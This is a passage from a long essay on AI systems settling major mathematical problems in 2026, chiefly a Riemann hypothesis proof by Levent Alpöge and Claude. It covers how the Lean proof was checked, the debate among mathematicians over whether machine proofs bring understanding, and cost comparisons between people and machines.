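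In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) did not expect anyone to use this algorithm soon, but he thought that people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. To him, it mattered more that a barrier had fallen and others could build on the idea. Later progress supported his patience, and by 24 November OpenAI had proved that about n × √(log n) operations are enough, or about 5.5 billion for a billion points, before constant factors.

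### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The Millennium Prize problem is to prove this and also to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

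OpenAI released an AI proof of the first half on 26 October, along with a computer check. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. The second half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The idea behind the proof comes from an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians settled in the twentieth century. It concerns equations such as y² = x³ + 1, where only remainders on division by a prime count. When the prime is 7, 11 of the 49 possible pairs (x, y) solve this equation. One is x = 1 and y = 3, because 3² = 9 and 1³ + 1 = 2 leave the same remainder. For any prime p, one would expect about p solutions. For equations like this one, the number of solutions never differs from p by more than 2√p, which is about 5.3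 when p is 7. This bound is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove bounds of this kind. One constructs a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. The polynomial (x − 1)³, for instance, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1. The high multiplicity makes the bound sharp. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity 50 at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

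A polynomial has a multiple zero where it and its derivative are both zero. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because one can't take the derivative of a whole number.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's note explaining what happened. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an argument in OpenAI's release, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. By about 19 October, he and Claude had a very simple new proof of one of the Riemann hypothesis's easier relatives. He then looked for a situation in ordinary number theory where the same ideas might work together, and steered Claude towards it.

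From there, by his own account, Claude far outpaced him. Its key suggestion was to replace multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity, and the number of lifts grows like the square root of the range of numbers, so a sum over primes up to a million would need on the order of a thousand. The proof was complete on 16 November, 41 days after OpenAI's release.

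OpenAI's model supplied the starting point, Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied the decisive idea and most of the technical work. The proof also relies heavily on existing mathematics. According to Torres, the Italian number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

This division of labour is less certain than the theorem, because only Alpöge has described it, he works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge openly admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. However, he had little reason to play down his part in solving such a famous problem.

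Claude covered 67.2% of the zeros in August with a non-mathematician prompting it, and all of them with Alpöge. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much an expert adds, because Alpöge also spent weeks rather than days, could build on OpenAI's results, and may have had a better model.

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft of a purely human proof by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford. Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the plan had been to spend another year polishing it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which AI models had helped them find. Masullo says that the draft is far from ready.

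### How volunteers checked it

Alpöge released only Lean code, because Claude's ordinary-language versions were more than 250,000 pages long. The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no comments. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof on his blog, Xena. The volunteers used them as a checklist.

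1. *Does the Lean statement match the theorem?* Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for n of 3 or more, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. Other theorems are much harder to state. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.
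2. *Does the code compile?* When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. For the Riemann hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code first, shortly before noon on the day of the release. Dozens of others did the same within a day and all got the same file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Lean is also a programming language, so a file can change what a symbol means or slip in an extra assumption. The volunteers compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, as described earlier. They also searched the code for placeholders and new axioms, and found none. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
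4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several kernels by different programmers accepted the proof. They included two for which there is a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent.

Claude wrote the first of the two verified kernels, con-leche, and proved it correct under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude therefore wrote one of the programs that checked its Riemann proof, but kernels it had not written also accepted that proof, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still let an error through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same fault is very unlikely to exist in both languages. He also proved that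 the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Maier reports that a few of the slowest checks were still running the next morning and that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. A shorter proof settled the matter within days. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the argument in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled this version at the University of Waterloo and ran it through six kernels, all of which accepted it.

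There is also good evidence that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. An inequality due to the French mathematician Guy Robin, like Lagarias's, is true exactly if the hypothesis is. Robin's inequality is that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). It fails at n = 5,040, where the sum is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. Maier reports that volunteers derived Robin's inequality in Lean by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization, which would probably not have worked if the hypothesis had been misstated.

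Alpöge's release also includes four theorems about the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for *Dirichlet L-functions*. These are versions of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among patterns such as their last digit. Below 100, for example, five primes end in 1, seven in 3, six in 7 and five in 9. The theorems limit how uneven such counts can become for large numbers. Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions, such as those attached to elliptic curves, which the release doesn't prove. Alpöge expects the method to extend to at least some further cases.

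### Which problems fall

A sceptic in August could reasonably have said that AI mostly finds counterexamples. The Next Web's account of Gowers's post that month explains that one can look for these by guessing until something works. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts that summer's results into counterexamples and known techniques that experts hadn't thought of applying. Its main counterexample is to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial rules such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Another polynomial rule undoes this one by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y). The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial rule passes a certain simple test based on its derivatives, some polynomial rule undoes it. AI found a rule that passes the test but has no such inverse, which was quick to check even though the rule was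 hard to find.

Only 21% of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis result was not a counterexample. The release showed that Gowers, who never thought models could only find counterexamples, was right.

Another explanation is that the laboratories picked problems that suit machines. They certainly chose what to work on, and they had good reason to expect success on Navier–Stokes. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems current tools can solve, and that agents can explore a path once people have found it. The commenter doubted that OpenAI would spend tens of millions of dollars on P versus NP, where nobody has found a path.

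In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, accepts that people could reasonably have asked whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis answers this question. It was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that it became famous only after a machine had solved it.

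This is a strong argument against the claim that AI can settle only problems that are unusually easy for machines, but it doesn't show that AI will settle most hard problems. A list drawn up for other reasons is a better test. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its Millennium problems for their importance, and six of the seven were still open at the start of 2026. AI settled two of them, and half of a third, in under three months. That is far more than 9%, though six problems are a tiny sample and the laboratories spent much more effort on each. They also chose which of the six to attack, so the remaining ones may be harder for machines.

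People had already built a large body of relevant theory or a promising plan for each Millennium problem that has been solved. Alpöge and Claude used decades of number theory, OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof rests on earlier human work, and experts had been getting closer to solving Navier–Stokes. P versus NP is different because the best-known approaches run into proven barriers. The amount of useful human groundwork therefore seems to predict what AI can settle better than a problem's fame or logical form does. If AI proves that P ≠ NP using little existing theory, this explanation is wrong.

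Some mathematicians object to the choice of problems for a different reason. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this to Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. The complaint is about who should do the work, and it doesn't show that the problems were unimportant. Mathematicians had already posed these problems, so they are a fair sample of natural problems, except that the laboratories could choose among them. They provide the kind of evidence that Dean and Naibo lacked in 2024.

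In August, Gowers also described what would convince him that models had reached human level on a much wider range of problems. They would have to start proving theorems by methods that are new and surprising, that seem natural with hindsight, and that are hard to stumble on by accident. By September he no longer doubted that models could prove interesting theorems. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that they can clearly do so without the insights into human methods that his own group had been working on, and that one of the group's main motivations has therefore disappeared. (He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but that the company has never paid him.)

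Claude's chain of theta lifts is the best candidate so far for the kind of method he described. Alpöge was amazed that the length of the chain was a square root, then wondered what else it could be. Other mathematicians may also find the idea natural, but only if they can follow the proof.

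## Settling a statement and understanding why it is true

On 21 November mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone could explain why. People who prove a hard theorem usually come to understand it along the way, so "finding a result" normally covers both settling a statement and understanding why it is true.

A domino puzzle shows the difference between settling a statement and understanding why it is true. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the other 62? A program could settle the question by trying every arrangement and finding that none works. The explanation is that every domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other. The same argument settles the puzzle for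 a board of a million squares, and for any two missing squares of the same colour, without any search.

The explanation also raises the question of whether dominoes can always cover the board when one black and one white square are missing. Ralph Gomory showed that they can. A closed loop can pass through all 64 squares, and the colours alternate along it, so removing one square of each colour leaves stretches of even length, which dominoes can cover. Seeing that this question is worth asking is a third achievement, separate from settling a statement and explaining it.

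### What a proof is for

Knowing that a statement is true can be useful without any explanation. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if a generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Eric Bach later showed that, for a number n, it is then enough to repeat one short calculation for each whole number up to 2 × (ln n)², which is about 106,000 when n has 100 digits. Alpöge and Claude's theorem covers the functions that this result needs, so the test now has a complete proof, and a programmer can rely on it without having heard of theta lifts. (The test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena announced in 2002 needs no such hypothesis, but it is slower.)

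William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought that mathematicians want proofs to help them understand why a statement is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with that of how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

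Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought the subject was not exhausted, and that he had given others theorems without enough of the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and many others went on to prove theorems there.

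Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2024) that a formally correct proof can be worthless to mathematicians, for instance because the theorem has no connection to anything else they study. They cite the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

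Weatherall and Wolfson also took it as obvious that automated provers can't have new ideas. Claude's chain of theta lifts is a strong counterexample. Unlike the oracle, AI systems also produce proofs, which people can study. But a proof of 17 million lines is closer to an oracle's answer than to an ordinary proof, at least until someone rewrites it.

### The declarations and replies of 2026

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. They wrote that when a person solved a famous problem, it was a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Companies that use these problems as benchmarks can get the solutions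 without the insight, and then rely on mathematicians to do the remaining work. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because solutions then arrive faster than people can absorb them.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. (Another letter that month, which Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced on behalf of 42 mathematicians, was about the dangers of AI to humanity.)

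Gowers agreed that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those by 6 and 6. He found that the same process also ends in a constant for fourth powers, fifth powers and so on. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

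He declined to sign because he doesn't think there is one correct attitude to problems. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, and others seek understanding to solve problems. He didn't want to tell many mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. He agreed that mathematics is in a crisis, and he worried that it would divide mathematicians bitterly. His description of mathematicians is convincing, but it gives the problem-solvers little reassurance, since machines compete with them most directly.

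András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argued against keeping some problems off limits to AI. He thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. If AI could find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, he said, nobody would accept a slower search to give researchers the rewarding experience of finding it. He also pointed out that people can study and generalise a readable AI proof, and that solved problems usually lead to deeper questions.

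This is a strong case against a ban, but the medallists hadn't asked for one. The comparison with medicine is weaker as an answer to them, because a cure helps patients even if nobody understands it, while most theorems benefit the public only through people who can use the ideas in them.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that mathematics is valuable because of the understanding it gives, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups is already too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb, so people may have to interpret an AI proof together. However, people wrote that classification, so someone understood each part when it was written. The Riemann proof had parts that no person had read when Alpöge released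 it.

### How much of the Riemann proof people understand

The Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the release. The group wrote that nobody could be certain the proof was correct, which was no longer true the next day. Its more serious objections were that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that the hypothesis had been valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, which this proof did not do "in the same way". When a person publishes a proof, others can ask about any step, but Alpöge admitted that he could not have answered all such questions.

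Claude's prose version of the proof did not help mathematicians understand it. Alpöge first put its length at more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later Alpöge called the figure a joke, that the real length is about 60,000 pages, and that he expects most of it to be unnecessary. The prose version's first theorem began with the fact that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

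The outline is much easier to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes up to x never exceed their expected size by much more than √x, for long stretches of x.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push one of these sums over that limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there are no such zeros.
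3. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part 1/2, so there are none to the left of it either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The first step contains the theta lifts and nearly all the difficulty, so an explanation of the proof has to explain that step.

Several people have tried. Rubinstein wrote a working guide with help from three companies' AI models. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), also written with AI help, sets out the whole argument using only published results and no Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation. Luke Sernau's team released its shortened Lean proof in two editions.

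| Released | Account | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind step 1 |
| 25 November | Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| 25 November | Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| End of November | Liu's written proof | nearly 700 pages | Nothing, if it has no errors |
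| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | a short paper | One estimate in step 1 |

In five days, Sernau's team, working with Claude, produced a readable edition of the proof less than a fiftieth as long as the original, so machines can help to simplify proofs. But the compact edition is a quarter as long as the readable one, presumably because readers need material that the kernel doesn't, so the shortest proof is not necessarily the one that people understand best.

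The short prose accounts omit parts of the hard step, and the only complete account is as long as a large textbook. Liu thanks a colleague for pointing out an error in it. Before November, an error in the only written proof could have cast doubt on the theorem. Now such an error affects only the explanation, so people can publish rough explanations early and improve them.

Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, calls the gap between a checked proof and a full explanation an "understanding debt". He thinks mathematicians have to close this gap because "methods only travel through minds". The first evidence on this is mixed. According to Liu, two independent preprints on 29 November extended the method to the zeta functions of larger number systems, such as the one formed by adding √2 to the ordinary fractions. One preprint was by Liu and the other by AxiomMath, a company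 that builds AI for mathematics. Both use theta lifts in the same way, but they reach the result by quite different routes.

The idea was therefore reusable within nine days, which counts against the Association's pessimism. But Liu relied on AI for the written proof, and AxiomMath is an AI company, so AI may have transferred part of the method. If so, Fukui's reason for paying the debt is weaker than he thought, though Thurston's reason, that people want to understand, is unaffected.

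Two weeks is also very little time. Fukui recalls that Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and that other mathematicians spent years writing accounts that filled in the details. On 24 November three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Machines are already good at explaining established mathematics. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive site for general readers. They can move a slider to see why the sum that defines the zeta function settles on a value only for inputs above 1. But many people had explained this before, so the site doesn't show that a model can explain an argument nobody has explained yet.

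Formal checking can itself teach people something, such as exactly what a proof is missing. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer suggested that he formalize the proof. To do so in Lean, he had to state as a separate claim a step he had passed over. He had shown that a certain expression is not the square of any polynomial, but he also needed to prove that its values are never squares, and he had not. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

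### Who chooses the questions

In April, before AI had settled any of the famous problems, Bessis (2026) argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that proving theorems was never the hardest part of mathematics. He took as his motto Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". His example is a theorem that he ranks second among his own results. It was easy to prove, and the hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation. If this is typical, AI has taken over the work that earns mathematicians jobs and prizes, but has done little of the most important work, which is finding good definitions and sensing which theorems should exist.

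Bessis is persuasive about how mathematicians assign credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes a remedy: new and compelling explanations should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. But the conjecture also showed that Bessis's definition was good. Without theorems, it is hard to tell a deep definition from one that merely sounds deep. Bessis's experience also doesn't show that machines can't invent definitions, though so far they have mostly worked with ones that people made.

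Mathematicians will not run out of questions. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, considers what would happen if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other areas of mathematics. He thinks it would be as naive to believe this had "solved number theory" as to believe the periodic table had solved chemistry.

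In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) holds that it is mathematicians' job to decide which questions matter. Outsiders accuse them of unfairly changing their standards when they value proofs less after machines learn to produce them. He replies that nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold after someone invented alchemy. The significance of a theorem comes from the people who care about it, and a machine cannot decide what matters to them.

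No advance in AI could refute this claim, because it is about whose judgement counts. For the same reason, it doesn't show that people will be better than machines at finding good questions. A machine might predict more reliably than mathematicians which questions they will be glad to have asked. People would still have the final say, but they might rarely want to change the machine's choices.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, accept that AI may eventually become better at formulating and ranking questions. They still see a need for mathematicians because they think mathematics also has to be part of human culture and develop people's ability to think. They want the profession to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. In hiring, they would rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, since a paper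 is no longer decisive evidence of its author's ability.

### A fair test of equal understanding

An oral examination is a good starting point for comparing people with machines too, because it tests what someone can do with an argument. Weatherall and Wolfson cite a helpful criterion from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who thinks a proof should let readers come to know the result for themselves, without relying on the author's word. One could test explanations this way:

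1. Choose theorems that have a correct proof but no published explanation.
2. Have experts and AI systems write separate explanations of each theorem.
3. Give each reader one explanation, without revealing who wrote it.
4. Take away the text and any AI tools, then ask the reader to find a planted error in the proof, say where it fails if one condition is dropped, and prove a new statement that needs the same idea.
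5. Repeat the questions some months later.

In the domino puzzle, someone who had only memorised the answer for the chessboard would be stuck if asked about a 10 × 10 board with two other squares missing. Gowers's 2013 experiment, in which readers guessed which proofs a program had written, couldn't detect this difference between knowing an answer and understanding why it is true, because readers can judge the style of a proof without learning anything from it.

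This compares people and machines as teachers. To compare their own understanding, one would ask both the same questions, all newer than the machine's training data, and limit the number of attempts, since a machine that tries 10,000 approaches and keeps the one that works may only be good at searching.

How well machines choose questions is the hardest thing to test. Specialists could work on equal numbers of questions from people and machines without knowing which were which, but it might take ten years to see which questions led to useful results, and by then the machines would be long out of date.

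Nobody seems to have run such a comparison on research mathematics. The Riemann proof would suit a first trial, because most of the explanations are so new that few people have read them. Number theorists could study Liu's 700 pages, put them away, and try to use a chain of theta lifts on a problem the text doesn't mention.

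## The cost of a proof for people and for computers

People and computers are easier to compare by the time and money they use than by their understanding. The efficiency of a person or a machine is the number of results of a given difficulty that they produce per unit of a resource such as calendar time, working hours, money, arithmetic operations or energy. Which of the two is more efficient can depend on the resource counted.

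### One problem in five units

The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years when OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours. In calendar time, the agents were much faster than human mathematicians.

The result is closer when measured in working hours. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Nobody has added up the hours mathematicians spent on the problem, but a few hundred specialists who each gave it part of a career could have spent as many. They had not solved it, so their total would have kept growing.

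OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's announcement, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, enough to pay 65 mathematicians $100,000 each for a year.

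Arithmetic operations are harder to count. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, and that 10^15 would probably be enough. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, does about 10^15. By that estimate, one H100 does as much arithmetic as one brain, give or take a factor of 100. OpenAI has not published how much arithmetic its agents did, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

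An H100 draws about 700 watts and a human brain about 20. If electricity makes up a twentieth of the $6.5 million and costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it comes to 3.25 million kilowatt-hours. That would run one brain for about 18,500 years, or a whole human body, at 100 watts, for about 3,700 years. On these assumptions, people would have used far less energy than the computers, unless finishing the problem without AI would have taken them thousands of years of work.

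A mathematician deciding whether to give a problem to a machine cares about money and calendar time. Operations and energy are more informative about whether brains use a better method than machines, because wages and chip prices depend on much besides the method.

### Research calculations in physics

The best-controlled comparison with experts comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. In one, the task is to find the typical width of the disturbances that first develop near the surface of a flat plate as a fluid flows over it. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

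GPT-6 Astra, working alone with access to the web, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. Eight hours of a specialist's time at $50 an hour would cost $400, about 170 times as much. Several more of Astra's answers had seemed wrong until the specialists looked again and found the mistakes in their own solutions.

The test ran only once per model, so the exact scores are uncertain. The problems also extend known results with known techniques. By the time a physicist has such a problem, somebody has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a definite calculation. Chandra and colleagues don't think that current agents are good at those earlier stages, or at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first one turns out to be too hard.

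DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, cost less per correct answer than Astra. It got 27 of 50 problems right for $37 in total, or $1.39 each, compared with $2.37 for Astra. But a physicist given DeepSeek's 50 answers would not know which 23 were wrong, and finding out could take longer than doing the calculations. In mathematics, Lean can do that checking at almost no cost, so a cheap model that usually fails may still be worth using.

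### Open problems of Erdős

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured the cost of settling open mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the 68 open conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt per conjecture, no human help and a limit of $300. That amount would pay for six hours of a mathematician's time.

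GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four models settled none. The total cost was about $10,000 per solution, or five weeks of a mathematician's pay. That is cheap for a paper in a good journal, but no mathematicians tried the same 68 problems with the same budget. That budget would have paid for about six hours per problem, and they would probably have solved none in that time. However, people had already solved many other Erdős problems, and a list of open problems leaves them out.

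Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. One of the five, from 1931, was probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes. The proof cost $405 in one attempt and $1,384 in another, and two other attempts failed.

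The repeated attempts also help show whether a model that solves 9% of a list would solve more of it by trying again, which the October release left open. Astra tried 61 of the conjectures more than once, and 14 of those 192 attempts succeeded. Ten of the 14 were on two conjectures that it solved every time. It solved three others in some attempts but not all, and it failed in all 172 attempts on the remaining 56. Trying again therefore helped a little, but most of these problems were out of Astra's reach at these budgets.

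The scores may understate the models' ability, because a model that found a correct argument but could not formalize it within the budget got no credit.

### Costs of the largest results

The table also includes the larger projects. The costs for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes are the number of tokens the models wrote multiplied by the public price of $50 per million tokens.

| Result | Cost | What the figure covers |
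|---|---|---|
| One physics calculation | $2.33 | All 50 attempts |
| One of OpenAI's ten problems of August | Under $2,000 | Only problems that OpenAI announced as solved |
| One Erdős conjecture, benchmark run | About $10,000 | All 68 attempts |
| One Erdős conjecture, all runs | About $44,000 | About 200 attempts, some with larger budgets |
| Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem | About $300,000 | Text the models wrote |
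| Navier–Stokes | About $6.5 million | Text the models wrote, for this problem only |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | |

OpenAI calculated the August figure using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half of Astra's. If OpenAI had succeeded on only one problem in eleven, as it did in October, and had spent as much on each failure as on each success, the cost per result would have been up to $22,000 at those prices.

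The figures for Fermat and Navier–Stokes underestimate the full public price, because customers also pay for the text a model reads. In the physics test, the text Astra wrote accounts for only about $46 of its $116 bill. At the same ratio, Fermat would have cost about $750,000 and Navier–Stokes about $16 million. But a laboratory that runs its own model pays less than the public price, which partly offsets the underestimate.

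Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed how much computing he used on the Riemann hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out the omission on the day of the release. The blogger, who had just spent $1,300 on a smaller mathematical project, guessed that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation.

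The Fermat project allows a slightly better estimate of the cost of formalization. Anthropic reports that its agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce 13 million lines of Lean. At the same rate, 17.4 million lines would take eight billion tokens, or about $400,000. This excludes the search for the argument, which may have cost more or less. The earlier result on 67.2% of the zeros took 31 million tokens, according to Anthropic, or about $1,550.

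### What the prices leave out

Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint, made in a lecture this summer, that laboratories announce their successes but not their failures. Their own benchmark avoids this problem by reporting every attempt. Published mathematics also leaves out people's failures. In the first year after a German prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 wrong proofs, and no estimate of the effort spent on the theorem includes their time.

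Training is the largest cost left out. According to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Charging even 1% of that to mathematics would add nearly $100 million, more than the cost of all the searches in the table together. The fair share is debatable, since the same models also write software and answer customers' questions. A mathematician needs about 20 years of education, most of which is also useful for other things.

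Both people and computers also build on earlier mathematics. Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46 when Chandra and colleagues cut off its access to the web, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. Mathematicians learn from the literature too. Earlier work matters most when only one side can use it, as in the Fermat project, where Claude had Wiles's proof to follow. So the $300,000 can be compared with the cost of formalizing the theorem by hand, but not with the seven years Wiles spent finding a proof.

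People also guide the computers, and this work is seldom counted in the cost. It ranges from none in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, which allowed no guidance, to about six weeks of expert attention from Alpöge on the Riemann proof. Those weeks probably cost far less than the computing, but few people could have done the work.

### The labour of formalization

Formalization has the longest record of measured effort. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour work week. By 2014, Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought that an expert could formalize half a page to a page of substantial mathematics in a long day under ideal conditions, about three to five times as fast.

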